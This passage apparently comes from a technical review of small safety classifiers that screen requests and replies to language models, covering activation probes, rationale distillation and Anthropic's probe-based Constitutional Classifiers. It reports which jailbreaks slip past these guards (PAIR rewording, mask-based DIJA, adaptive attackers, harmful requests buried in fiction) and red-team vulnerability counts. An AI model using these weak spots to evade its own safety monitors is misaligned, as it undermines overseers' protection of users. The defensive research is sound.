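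Kavumba and colleagues compared StreamGuard with Qwen3Guard-Stream, which was trained to spot the first point where a reply has become harmful. At 8 billion parameters, StreamGuard had an average F1 of 81.9 on replies and 88.2 on requests, compared with 80.4 and 86.7 for Qwen3Guard-Stream. It missed 4.9% of 813 harmful replies, while Qwen3Guard-Stream missed 7.9%. But StreamGuard started from a Llama model and Qwen3Guard-Stream from a Qwen model, and their training data also differed, so these differences don't measure the gain from transfer. Measuring that would require comparing StreamGuard with an otherwise identical model trained on a single verdict per reply.

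Labeling more requests can be a better use of a labeling budget than averaging several replies to each one. With 16,000 replies, developers could label 1,000 requests sixteen times each or 16,000 requests once each. A student that treats a group of requests as alike averages their labels anyway, and the second plan gives it many more kinds of request to learn from. Repeated sampling makes more sense when harmful requests are scarce. It also matters for the test set, where a single chance refusal can make a correct prediction look like a false alarm. For evaluation, Larsen recommends one reply per request at temperature 0, three at low temperatures, and more at higher ones.

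### Waiting for the first token

A detector can avoid some of this uncertainty by letting the protected model begin. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ForeSight*, predict whether the finished reply will be harmful from the model's activations just after it has generated its first token. The procedure has five steps:

1. **Label complete replies.** The protected model answers each training request in full. Three judge models label the reply without seeing the request, and Wang and colleagues keep only the replies on which all three agree.
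2. **Record activations.** At each chosen layer, they save the vector of activations *h* that follows the first token.
3. **Select a few activations.** For each layer, they train a linear classifier to predict the label from *h*, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. The importance of activation *j* is *aⱼ = |W₁ⱼ − W₀ⱼ|*, the difference between its weights for harmful and harmless. They keep the most important activations, up to 35% of the total importance.
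4. **Cluster them.** An algorithm groups activations that rise and fall together across the training requests and replaces each group with its average.
5. **Train a small classifier.** They give more weight to layers whose linear classifiers did well on validation data, join the averages from all the layers, and train a small neural network on the result.

With Llama-3.1-8B and HarmEval, a collection of harmful requests, selection cut 92,160 activations to 39,284, and clustering cut those to 648. F1 rose from 73.5 with all the activations to 78.5 with the 648, or four more correct predictions out of 86.

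Wang and colleagues use "early safety signal distillation" to mean compressing features, not training a student to copy a teacher's outputs. The judges supply only yes-or-no labels. The activations are also needed at run time, because the protected model has to read the request and produce a token before the detector can work. Only the verdict on the full reply is used solely in training.

The next table gives ForeSight's F1 when Wang and colleagues trained it on one dataset and tested it on held-out examples from that dataset or on the other four.

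| Training dataset | Llama-3.1-8B, same dataset | Llama-3.1-8B, other four | Qwen3-8B, same dataset | Qwen3-8B, other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmEval | 78.5 | 59.3 | 83.1 | 61.7 |
| S-Eval | 73.7 | 58.6 | 72.0 | 72.2 |
| CatQA | 63.7 | 49.4 | 74.5 | 58.7 |
| ToxicChat | 79.3 | 52.7 | 81.5 | 64.5 |
| WildJailbreak | 70.5 | 41.9 | 72.5 | 59.6 |
| Average | 73.1 | 52.3 | 76.7 | 63.3 |

On unfamiliar datasets, the average score fell by 21 points for Llama and 13 for Qwen. Each score appears to be the average of two F1s, one for harmful replies and one for harmless ones. A classifier that always gives the same answer can score up to 50 on this measure, so some of the Llama detectors had learned little that transferred to the new datasets.

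Requiring all three judges to agree makes even the same-dataset scores optimistic. This rule removed about 24% of the Llama replies and 13% of the Qwen replies, and 32% of the Llama replies to ToxicChat requests. These are the borderline cases, which a deployed detector would still have to judge. ForeSight's scores rose with the number of judges who called a reply harmful, but the average rank correlation was only 0.34.

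The rule also left very few harmful replies from Qwen3-8B, which refuses more often. Only 9 of its 467 remaining HarmEval replies were harmful, and the published scores imply that one of these was among the 94 test examples. Both ForeSight and Latent Guard, a rival detector that reads all the first-token activations, caught it. ForeSight raised one false alarm and Latent Guard raised two.

The comparison nevertheless lists ForeSight at 83.06 and Latent Guard at 50.00. This seems to be because Latent Guard's figures are F1 scores for harmful replies alone. Its score here would be 74.5 if averaged over both classes. The other nine pairs of figures fit this explanation. When both methods are scored the same way, ForeSight's average lead over Latent Guard shrinks from 28 points to 5 on Qwen3-8B but stays between 10 and 11 on Llama-3.1-8B. Selecting and clustering activations still seems to help,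 but less than the published table suggests.

ForeSight's false alarms often came from sensitive requests that the model went on to answer safely. The activations evidently still reflect what the user asked as well as what the model is about to do. It is unclear how much the first token of the reply adds. The classifier was less accurate on activations from before that token, but Wang and colleagues had trained it on activations from after it. A classifier trained on the earlier activations might do better, but probing the request alone is a separate method with its own literature.

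Other detectors keep checking the reply as the model generates it. *AERIC* (2026) describes a monitor with 387 trained parameters that reads the protected model's activations at every token. Its training labels record where in a reply the harm begins, and one part of the monitor learns to predict whether harm will begin within a set number of tokens. Another part learns from pairs of safe and unsafe replies to the same request, which a request-only classifier would have to score identically. The monitor made replies 2.3% slower, compared with 79% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream. Its AUROC was slightly higher on two test sets (0.714 vs. 0.683 and 0.858 vs. 0.822), though the confidence intervals overlap.

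### Reading an empty reply

Most chatbots write from left to right, so they have no activations for words they haven't reached. Diffusion language models instead start with a reply made entirely of placeholders, called masks, and fill in many positions at once over several rounds. They therefore compute activations for every position in the reply before they have written anything.

Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, tested whether these activations reveal jailbreaks. They trained one linear classifier on the average activations of the request and another on those of the blank reply. Their detector, ReFuse, combines the two scores:

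*s = λ p_request + (1 − λ) p_reply*

It refuses the request if *s* reaches a threshold. The researchers chose λ and the threshold using validation data to balance missed attacks against false alarms.

The table gives results for LLaDA-8B, in percent. The first three columns show how often attacks succeeded. PAIR has a language model reword the request until the attack succeeds, and DIJA mixes masks into the request to exploit the way these models fill in blanks. The last column shows how often the system refused requests from XSTest that look unsafe but are harmless.

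| Detector | Average of nine attacks | PAIR | DIJA | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 100 | 97.1 | 12.2 |
| Request activations | 11.3 | 1.7 | 63.4 | 12.2 |
| Blank-reply activations | 11.6 | 30.0 | 6.3 | 20.0 |
| ReFuse | 3.3 | 0.6 | 8.6 | 15.6 |

The two classifiers are about equally good on average but miss different attacks, so combining them helps a great deal, though the combination refuses a few more harmless requests that look unsafe. Results were similar on LLaDA 1.5, a later version, where attack success fell from 61.1% to 4.0%. On Dream-7B it fell from 44.3% to 13.2%, but an attack that buries the request inside a harmless-looking task still succeeded 87% of the time. On LLaDA-8B, an attacker who could see the detector's scores and keep rewording succeeded on 11% of harmful goals after nine rounds.

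ReFuse learns from labeled requests rather than from replies, although it reads activations at the reply's positions. Its 2,048 training examples are half harmful and half harmless. The blank-reply activations are also a computed signal, because the model computes them from the request before it samples anything. They probably help because the model processes the request differently when it has blanks to fill, which exposes some attacks that don't show up in the request's own activations. A small request classifier could use ReFuse's scores as training targets, but Hazimeh and colleagues tested them only at run time.

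### Substitute replies from small models

The draft-model guard of Cai and colleagues, described earlier, uses little compute to generate substitutes for the reply at run time. A model with 125 or 135 million parameters writes 20 drafts, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard reads each one with the request. The system blocks the request if at least four drafts (more than 15%) are unsafe.

The method relies on jailbreaks written for large models also working on small ones. Cai and colleagues found that they do, but unreliably. Ordinary requests almost never led to an unsafe draft, while the share of unsafe drafts from jailbreaks ranged from none to all. If a jailbreak has an independent 10% chance of making each draft unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe draft in 20 is 88%, but the chance of at least four is only 13%. A lower threshold would catch many more such attacks, at the risk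 of more false alarms.

The guard let through 98% of harmless requests, the same as Llama Guard without drafts. These requests were ordinary writing, reasoning and knowledge tasks, so the figure doesn't measure how the guard treats harmless requests that look harmful.

The drafts also show what a tiny model with weak safety training would do, and the protected model may behave better or worse. That makes them less accurate than reply labels for predicting the protected model's behavior, but they don't become obsolete when a company replaces that model. Developers could combine the two approaches by generating and judging drafts for every training request, then training a small student to predict the share that are unsafe. The 20 drafts and the 8-billion-parameter guard would then be needed only for a single round of training, instead of for every user request. Cai and colleagues used the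 drafts only at run time, so the gain from combining the approaches is unknown.

### When the protected model changes

A classifier trained on one model's replies may not suit a later model. If the later model is safer, the problem is mild, because the classifier mainly blocks some requests that would now get a safe answer. The problem is more serious if the later model has different weaknesses.

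In the corpus of Mishra and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 14B gave harmful replies to about 90 of the 6,000 requests and Gemma 3 27B to about 370. Suppose a company trained its filter on the Qwen replies and then switched to Gemma. At least 280 of the requests that Gemma answers harmfully would have been labeled "safe" in training, even if Gemma also gave harmful replies to every request that Qwen did.

Smaller updates may do less damage, but the available evidence is about activations, not reply labels. Hazimeh and colleagues trained ReFuse on LLaDA-8B and used it unchanged on LLaDA 1.5, a version of LLaDA-8B with a little more training. Attacks succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.0% for a detector trained on LLaDA 1.5. On LLaDA-8B, attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time against the detector trained on LLaDA 1.5, compared with 3.3% against the one trained on LLaDA-8B. But ReFuse learns whether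 requests are harmful, which doesn't change with the model, so this result doesn't show that reply labels would stay valid after an update.

The most direct remedy is to send all the training requests to the new model and judge its replies, which takes computing time but little human work. Developers can also collect replies from several models from the start, as Kavumba and colleagues did to make their targets depend less on any one model. A stricter version would label a request risky if any of the models answers it harmfully. In Mishra and colleagues' corpus, that rule would label 8.5% of requests risky, compared with an average of 3.7% for a single model.

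Developers can also keep both kinds of label and give the student two outputs, one predicting whether the prompt is harmful and the other whether the reply will be. The first would still flag a dangerous request that the current model reliably refuses, and the second would also flag requests that look innocent but tend to produce harmful replies. After an update to that model, only the second output would need new labels.

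## Learning from written reasoning and extra annotations

A rationale explains why a request is harmful or harmless, often in a few hundred tokens, whereas a larger guard's score is one number and a verdict on a reply is a yes or no. Developers hope that a classifier trained on rationales will learn what makes a request harmful, not just which words harmful requests tend to contain. Writing a rationale for every request at deployment takes too long, so a small classifier would have to train on rationales and then answer without them.

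### Adding rationales to a safety dataset

Most safety datasets contain only labels, so developers ask a strong language model to write the rationales. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) at NVIDIA gave DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, each request with its reply, a list of harm categories and the correct labels. They told it to reason about why the labels applied and not to mention that it had seen them. They read 100 of the rationales and found that some were repetitive or rambling, or referred to the labels. They then filtered the rationales with text-matching rules and a judge model, and had the faulty ones rewritten.

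These rationales add information from outside the request, because DeepSeek-R1 saw the label and the reply when it wrote them. But it wrote them to justify the dataset's label, whether or not that label is correct. If someone has wrongly labeled the Wi-Fi request harmless, DeepSeek-R1 will probably write a plausible argument that it is harmless, and the student will learn both the error and the justification. A larger guard's score can partly offset a wrong label by differing from it, which a rationale written to fit the label can't do.

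Much of this work uses a corpus from *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which has about 127,000 examples with 460,000 reasoning steps. Liu and colleagues used it to train guards, also called GuardReasoner, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Each writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. A second round of training on hard examples taught the guards to prefer rationales that reach the right verdict.

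Across 13 test sets, the average F1 of GuardReasoner 8B was about 21 points higher than that of Llama Guard 3 8B. The two models had different training data, so the difference doesn't show how much the rationales contributed.

### Training on rationales without having to write them

A guard trained to always write a rationale before its verdict needs to write one at run time too. The rationale can also dominate the training loss. If a 300-token rationale comes before a three-token verdict and every token counts equally, the verdict makes up only about 1% of the loss.

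Researchers have tried three ways to use rationales in training and leave them out afterwards:

- **Mixing two kinds of example.** Sreedhar and colleagues trained a guard to write a rationale for half of its examples and to answer directly for the other half. A marker at the start of each example told the guard which to do. At run time, developers can always choose the direct answer.
- **Replacing the text gradually.** The guard begins by writing full rationales, and training then replaces them one step at a time with internal computation.
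- **Matching hidden states.** The student learns to reproduce the internal states of a teacher that has written out its reasoning.

The first two need a model that can generate text. An encoder can't write a rationale, so it would have to match the hidden states of a teacher that can, or predict short labels taken from the rationale.

### Replacing reasoning steps with hidden states

Sai, Wen and Chen (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, used gradual replacement to train a guard called CoLaGuard on the GuardReasoner corpus. They first trained it to write full rationales. They then removed the first reasoning step from every example and gave the model one hidden-state step in its place, then removed the second, and so on. About 80% of the examples have at most six steps, so they stopped at six hidden-state steps and removed any remaining text in a final stage.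 A rationale with eight steps goes through these stages:

| Stage | What follows the request |
|---|---|
| Warm-up | Steps 1 to 8 in words, then the verdict |
| 1 | One hidden-state step, steps 2 to 8 in words, then the verdict |
| 2 | Two hidden-state steps, steps 3 to 8 in words, then the verdict |
| 6 | Six hidden-state steps, steps 7 and 8 in words, then the verdict |
| Final | Six hidden-state steps, then the verdict |

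In ordinary writing, a model picks a token and then reads that token's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it) as its next input. In a hidden-state step, it picks no token and reads its own last hidden state *h* instead. Language models don't normally receive hidden states as input, which can make training unstable. Sai and colleagues therefore mixed *h* with *e*, an average of the embeddings of the likeliest next tokens, weighted by their probabilities:

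*next input = αh + (1 − α)e*

α was lowered from 1 to 0.6 early in this training. The 8-billion-parameter model also passes the mixture through a small trained adapter. The loss counts only the remaining words and the verdict. The hidden-state steps have no targets of their own, so training shapes them only through how well they help predict what follows.

The table gives F1 on requests, averaged over five test sets that count equally. Sai and colleagues measured the times on one graphics processor.

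| Guard | Parameters | Reasoning at run time | F1 on requests | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner | 8 billion | Written | 84.40 | 4,408 ms |
| CoLaGuard | 8 billion | Six hidden-state steps | 84.23 | 342 ms |
| GuardReasoner | 3 billion | Written | 83.91 | 3,801 ms |
| CoLaGuard | 3 billion | Six hidden-state steps | 84.28 | 319 ms |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | None | 84.02 | Not measured |
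| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | None | 79.94 | 111 ms |

CoLaGuard is a reasoning guard that is almost as accurate as GuardReasoner and, at the larger size, 12.9 times faster. But GuardReasoner is very slow, and CoLaGuard still takes three times as long as Llama Guard 3. Even CoLaGuard's 3-billion-parameter version is about ten times the size of the encoder that Zaratiana and colleagues built, so it is not a small request classifier.

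Sai and colleagues credit reasoning for CoLaGuard's lead over Llama Guard 3, but Llama Guard 3 learned from other data, and they didn't train a label-only control on the GuardReasoner corpus, which CoLaGuard learned from. WildGuard is a better comparison because Sai and colleagues describe it as a plain classifier and its training data is one of the corpus's four sources. It scores only 0.2 points below CoLaGuard. The gap grows to 2.1 points when larger test sets count for more, mostly because of ToxicChat, which is a source of the GuardReasoner corpus but not of WildGuard's training data. CoLaGuard's advantage could therefore come from training on data similar to the test data instead of from rationales.

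Sai and colleagues also removed hidden-state steps from the trained model. Average F1 over requests and replies was 80.92 with no steps, 82.31 with two, 82.43 with four and 83.78 with all six. They conclude that the steps improve performance, and that training on rationales helps even without them, because the zero-step version still beats Llama Guard 3 by over 5 points. The same difference in data weakens the second conclusion. The first is also uncertain, because a model trained with six steps may do badly without them even if a model trained from the start to answer directly would match the six-step version.

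*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) removes the need to take hidden-state steps one after another. The teacher writes the strongest harmless reading of a request, then the strongest harmful reading, then compares them. The student, LR-Guard, processes the request and 32 learned placeholder tokens after it in a single pass: 8 for the harmless reading, 8 for the harmful one and 16 for the comparison. Training pulls the student's hidden states at each group of placeholders towards the teacher's hidden states for the matching text.

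When the teacher's verdict is wrong, LR-Guard's training leaves out that verdict and the comparison behind it, and gives the two readings a quarter of their usual weight. This is a sensible way to limit inherited errors, since a teacher can describe both readings well and still choose the wrong one, but it works only if the dataset's own label is correct.

LR-Guard was 19.4 times faster than its teacher on single requests. Islam and colleagues trained versions on three datasets and tested each on all three, and LR-Guard beat its teacher in six of the nine combinations. But guards that don't reason came close here too. After training on the WildGuard data, LR-Guard scored 88.9 on WildGuard's test set and 82.3 on Aegis 2.0, another safety dataset, while WildGuard itself scored 88.9 and 81.9. LR-Guard's base model has 8 billion parameters, and the main results don't include a comparison with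 the same model trained on labels alone.

### Removing only the rationale

Na ran the missing comparison on the GuardReasoner corpus. Each example has a rationale and three labels: whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. Na trained the same model twice on the same examples, once to write the rationale and then the verdict, and once to give only the verdict. Both versions made one pass over the data with the same training schedule. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the three labels and three training runs.

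| Base model | Parameters | Writes a rationale first | Verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1.24 billion | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5 | 220 million | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| ModernBERT | 395 million | Can't write text | 82.90 |

On Llama 3.2, the rationale made no measurable difference. Scores varied between runs by a standard deviation of up to 0.4, so the test could have missed a true gain or loss of about half a point. T5 did much worse with rationales. Na attributes this partly to the model always continuing from a correct rationale in training, while at run time it has to continue from its own, which may be flawed. Na doesn't rely heavily on the T5 result.

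The ModernBERT encoder, which Na released as LeanGuard, scored highest and used about a hundredth of the compute. It also beat the published GuardReasoner-1B, which scored 82.05 after longer, two-stage training. ModernBERT is newer than the other models, so its lead may be unrelated to leaving out rationales. Requests account for only a third of the score, so these figures aren't comparable with those for CoLaGuard.

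Na's explanation of why rationales don't help uses the conditional mutual information introduced earlier. The rationale *R* that the guard writes at run time depends only on the request *X* and some random sampling, so it adds no information about the correct verdict *Y*:

*I(Y; R | X) = 0*

Na accepts that this is true almost by definition and that it doesn't settle the question, because a rationale, like other computed signals, can still make the verdict easier to compute. For example, a guard could decode a request written in cipher by writing out the plain text, then judge that text. A small model might not be able to do both in a single pass. Na expects reasoning to help where a policy has several interacting rules or requires looking something up.

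The argument also covers only rationales that the guard writes itself. A much larger model wrote the training rationales, often given the label and the reply, so they contain information that the request lacks. The argument does not settle whether a student can learn something lasting from them.

To test whether the guard's reasoning affects its verdicts, Na had it write several rationales for each input. A majority vote over them changed the verdict on only 5.08% of inputs. Na also trained a linear classifier to predict the verdict from the guard's hidden state at the end of the rationale, then applied it to states from the beginning and middle. The classifier's average confidence that the input was harmful was about 0.67 at both the beginning and the end. Na concludes that the guard mostly reaches its verdict first and then produces a rationale to justify it.

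The resampling result fits this conclusion but doesn't establish it. If reasoning reliably corrected the same initial mistake, the guard would also reach the same verdict every time. A better test would compare the guard's verdicts with and without reasoning. The probe comes closer to this, but average confidence could stay flat even if confidence rose on some inputs and fell on others.

LeanGuard is also the encoder that, as mentioned earlier, kept a strong F1 despite random errors in its training labels. The table compares it with T5:

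| Share of labels flipped | LeanGuard | T5, verdict only |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.04 | 80.02 |
| 10% | 82.16 | 78.68 |
| 20% | 81.54 | 76.99 |
| 30% | 80.56 | 75.43 |

LeanGuard loses only about 0.8 points for every 10% of training labels flipped. With 10% flipped, it still matches a GuardReasoner-1B trained on the original labels. But Na didn't train any reasoning guard on flipped labels, so we can't tell whether rationales make a guard more or less sensitive to them.

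The difference is much larger at a strict threshold. When the threshold allows false alarms on 1% of harmless inputs, LeanGuard catches 44.8% of harmful ones and the reasoning guard catches 10.1%. In the earlier example of a million requests with 100 harmful ones, LeanGuard would raise about 45 true alarms and the reasoning guard about 10, and each guard would also raise roughly 10,000 false ones. Na explains that after writing a rationale, the reasoning guard gives almost every input a score close to 0 or 1, so raising the threshold can't separate doubtful cases from clear ones.

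This is a serious drawback for a filter, but its cause is uncertain. The two guards differ in architecture as well as in reasoning, and Na doesn't report the same measure for the Llama model that gives only verdicts. Developers might get finer scores from a reasoning guard by averaging its verdicts over several rationales, although that would make it even slower.

### Rationales used only in training

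Na's reasoning model writes its rationale at run time, so the comparison tests whether writing a rationale improves verdicts, not whether training on rationales improves a classifier that answers directly. The mixed training of Sreedhar and colleagues does test the latter, because the resulting guard can answer with or without a rationale. They trained all the guards below on the WildGuard data. The scores are F1 averaged over five sets of requests.

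| Training | Answer at run time | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Gemma 3, 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | Direct | 0.834 | 0.808 |
| Half with rationales | Direct | 0.849 | 0.822 |
| Half with rationales | After a rationale | 0.849 | 0.833 |
| All with rationales | After a rationale | 0.846 | 0.835 |

The difference between the first two rows is a transfer gain, as defined earlier. It is about 0.015 for both models and requires no extra computation at run time. Writing a rationale doesn't improve the larger model further, which agrees with Na's result, but it improves the smaller one by another 0.011.

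The gain comes almost entirely from two test sets. For the larger model, F1 rose by 0.072 on OpenAI Moderation and 0.027 on ToxicChat, and fell slightly on the other three. The smaller model shows a similar pattern, with gains of 0.053 and 0.023. On WildGuard's own test set, rationales lowered F1 by 0.005 and 0.010 on the two models. Rationales therefore seem to have helped with requests unlike the training data, which is where a deployed filter most needs to improve.

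These results warrant caution. Sreedhar and colleagues report a spread of less than 0.005 across repeated answers from the same trained guard, but training the guard again could change its scores by more. The gain in F1 could also come from a better-placed threshold instead of better ranking. Sai and colleagues' results don't show the benefit on OpenAI Moderation, where GuardReasoner with 8 billion parameters scores 72.0 and WildGuard, without reasoning, scores 72.1.

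Research outside moderation also suggests that how models are trained on rationales matters. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) compared several ways to train on rationales when the model has to answer directly. Only one, Align, consistently beat training on labels alone, and it was important to keep enough weight on the labels. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) found that models that write a rationale before their prediction did much worse than models trained to give only the answer, with an average AUROC of about 0.60 compared with 0.73. Neither a larger training set nor a base model designed for reasoning eliminated the difference.

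### Do rationales reduce the number of examples needed?

Sreedhar and colleagues also argue that reasoning guards need far less data. Trained with rationales for 5,000 randomly chosen examples, their 8-billion-parameter guard had an F1 of 0.852 on requests. The label-only guard had 0.834 after training on the full dataset, which is more than fifteen times larger. This would help a company writing a new policy, since it could afford to have a strong model explain a few thousand cases.

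However, they didn't train a label-only guard on the same 5,000 examples. If a label-only guard's score also levelled off at 5,000 examples, both kinds of guard would need equally little data, and the rationales would explain only the remaining difference in score.

The curve they report also mixes the amount of data with the amount of training. Every guard on it made the same number of passes over its examples, so those with fewer examples had less training overall:

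| Examples with rationales | Passes over the data | F1 on requests |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 0.726 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.779 |
| 2,500 | 5 | 0.840 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 0.844 |
| 500 | 50 | 0.838 |

The first four scores are averages over four random subsets, and the last comes from a separate experiment with one set of 500. Fifty passes over 500 examples involve as much training as five passes over 5,000, and the scores are nearly the same. Most of the rise from 0.726 to 0.844 therefore seems to come from longer training rather than more examples.

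Results on the GuardReasoner corpus don't show the same plateau. CoLaGuard's F1 on requests rose by 0.5 points between 8,000 and 30,000 examples, and by another 1.1 points between 30,000 and 127,000. LeanGuard, which is trained on labels alone, without rationales, reached 81.43 with a quarter of the corpus, about 1.5 points below its score with the full corpus. This small difference suggests that a modest number of examples may be enough with or without rationales.

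The three studies could all be right, because each trained a different set of models. Sai and colleagues trained all their models on rationales, so they had no label-only model. Na compared label-only models with models that write rationales at run time, but had none that trained on rationales and answered directly. Sreedhar and colleagues trained all three kinds of model, but only at larger sizes and with the full dataset.

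One experiment could reconcile them. Researchers would train one small model on the GuardReasoner corpus in three ways: on labels alone, on mixed examples with direct answers, and on rationales that it also writes at run time. They would repeat this with 500, 5,000, 30,000 and 127,000 examples, keep total training equal, and score requests separately from replies. If rationales reduce the need for labels, the mixed model's lead should be large with 500 examples and shrink as the data grows. If they mainly help with unfamiliar requests, the lead should persist on OpenAI Moderation even with the whole corpus. If only larger models can benefit, a model with 1 billion parameters should show no lead with any number of examples.

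Reasoning at run time may still be worth the extra computation when the policy changes. Sreedhar and colleagues tested their guards on policies that differ from the training policy, such as a ban on tax advice or an allowance for slurs in a video game. With 8 billion parameters, the label-only guard averaged 0.845 and the guard trained only on rationales averaged 0.878. The mixed guard averaged 0.855 when it answered directly and 0.868 when it wrote a rationale. With 4 billion parameters, all four scores were between 0.831 and 0.835, so even this benefit may require a larger model than most request filters can use.

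A reasoning guard can also help choose training examples. Sreedhar and colleagues ran one four times on each training example, and it was right all four times on 85% of them. They repeated the borderline examples, which it got right two or three times, in a further round of training. F1 on requests rose only from 0.846 to 0.849. They tested this on the reasoning guard itself, but developers could also repeat these examples when training a small encoder. Repeating them would resemble the example weighting in SVM+.

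### Short annotations as second tasks

Much of a rationale may be unnecessary. Sreedhar and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 shorten its rationales from about 300 tokens to a single sentence of about 15, and the resulting guard scored an F1 of 0.842 on requests, compared with 0.846 for full rationales. A short label might therefore hold most of the useful content, and even a small encoder can learn to predict a label.

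GLiGuard, an encoder by Zaratiana and colleagues, learns the ordinary safe-or-unsafe labels alongside the GPT-4.1 labels mentioned earlier for unsafe examples. The GPT-4.1 labels cover 14 harm categories, such as "privacy violation", and 11 attack strategies, such as "roleplay bypass".

Safe examples received the label "benign" automatically, so that label duplicates the safety label, and the extra labels add information only about how a request is unsafe. GLiGuard can't learn from them to distinguish a harmless question about locks from a harmless story about a burglary, though many false alarms come from harmless requests on such subjects.

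Zaratiana and colleagues keep the extra outputs at run time instead of discarding them. They tested four rules for when to flag a request:

| Flag a request if GLiGuard predicts | OpenAI Moderation | Aegis 2.0 | WildGuardTest | SimpleSafetyTests | HarmBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Unsafe" | 73.0 | 85.7 | 87.4 | 93.4 | 95.8 | 87.0 |
| "Unsafe" or a harm category | 69.0 | 85.2 | 87.5 | 97.7 | 99.0 | 87.7 |
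| "Unsafe" or an attack strategy | 70.3 | 84.5 | 87.3 | 95.6 | 98.5 | 87.2 |
| Any of the three | 66.9 | 84.4 | 87.4 | 98.7 | 99.3 | 87.3 |

They chose the rule with the highest average, which also flags requests with a predicted harm category. But each added condition can only flag more requests, and the gains come from SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, which contain only clearly harmful requests. On the other three sets, the chosen rule lowers the average from 82.0 to 80.6. The plain "unsafe" output would probably work better for traffic that is almost entirely harmless.

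This experiment changes only how GLiGuard combines its outputs. All four rows use the same trained encoder, so even the first row includes any benefit from learning the extra labels. Zaratiana and colleagues didn't train an encoder without those labels, so the size of any benefit is unknown. WildGuard, which learned from the same dataset without the extra labels, averages 88.0 on the five sets, but it has over 20 times as many parameters.

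GLiGuard's remaining errors suggest that adding a label for a problem isn't enough to solve it. Although "roleplay bypass" is one of its 11 strategy labels, harmful requests embedded in long fictional stories were among its main misses. It also flagged harmless sentences containing words such as "punish" or "burn it down". It might have made even more of these errors without the extra labels, but confirming this would require a training run without them, which is missing.

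Annotations can also mark which words make a request unsafe. The datasets that Islam and colleagues used list these phrases for each unsafe request, and LR-Guard learns to output them with its verdict. As noted earlier, they should be easier to learn from than the simulation by Lopez-Paz and colleagues suggests. But only unsafe requests have them, so, like GLiGuard's categories, the phrases don't show why "burn it down" is harmless in one sentence and a threat in another.

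## Using the internal activations of the protected model

The protected model computes activations whenever it processes a request, so unlike rationales, they don't have to be written or generated for each training example. Activations are useful because a model far larger than any filter has already interpreted the text. A probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input, can use that interpretation.

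### Where a filter can read activations

Activations are a borderline case because their availability at run time depends on where the filter runs.

| Where the filter runs | Activations in training | Activations at run time |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the company's own serving system | Yes | Yes, at almost no extra cost |
| On a user's device, in front of the company's hosted model | Yes, if the company trains the filter | No |
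| In front of another company's model | Only from a substitute, such as an open model | Only by running the substitute too |

*OMNIGUARD* (2025) trains a small network on a model's averaged activations, so its method applies only to open models. Filters that run on ordinary local hardware are also fairly common. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues list cost, delay and the need to keep data on site as reasons for using them.

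Even inside the serving system, a probe has the disadvantage that the protected model must process a request before the probe can score it. A text-only filter can reject the request first and save that computation.

### What a linear probe computes

The simplest probe is linear. If *h* is the list of activations at one token, the probe's score is

*p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^−a)*

Here *w* holds one weight per activation and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts only *w* and *b*, not the protected model. The sum *w·h + b* is the logit, which can be any number, and σ converts it to a probability.

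Suppose a model had only three activations, with *h* = (2, −1, 0.5), *w* = (1.2, 0.4, −0.6) and *b* = −1. The logit is 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.3 − 1 = 0.7, and the score is 0.67. Real models have thousands of activations per layer, but the calculation is the same.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. They estimate about 8 billion operations per token for a separate guard with 4 billion parameters, over 20,000 times as many.

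A linear probe scores every token, so developers need a rule for combining the scores into one decision. The choice of rule matters a lot for long inputs.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's earlier system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), used one fine-tuned classifier for requests and another for replies, with no probes. Language models generated the training examples from a written list of rules for permitted and prohibited content. In automated tests on chemical weapons, the system refused over 95% of new jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The classifiers increased computation by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

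The system that Cunningham and colleagues described in January 2026 covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the activations of the protected model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, throughout the request and the reply. When the probe's score exceeds a threshold, which happens for about 5.5% of traffic, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier, fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. It then combines the two logits:

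*z_final = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier*

If the probe gives 2 and the second classifier gives −3, the result is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, or a probability of 0.44. The second classifier can therefore reverse the probe's decision, but only if it is fairly confident.

The table compares this system with three without a probe. Paid testers tried to break each one, and an attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

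| System | Relative computation (%) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Refusals on real traffic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and reply | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073 |
| One classifier reads request and reply together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038 |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier combined | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050 |

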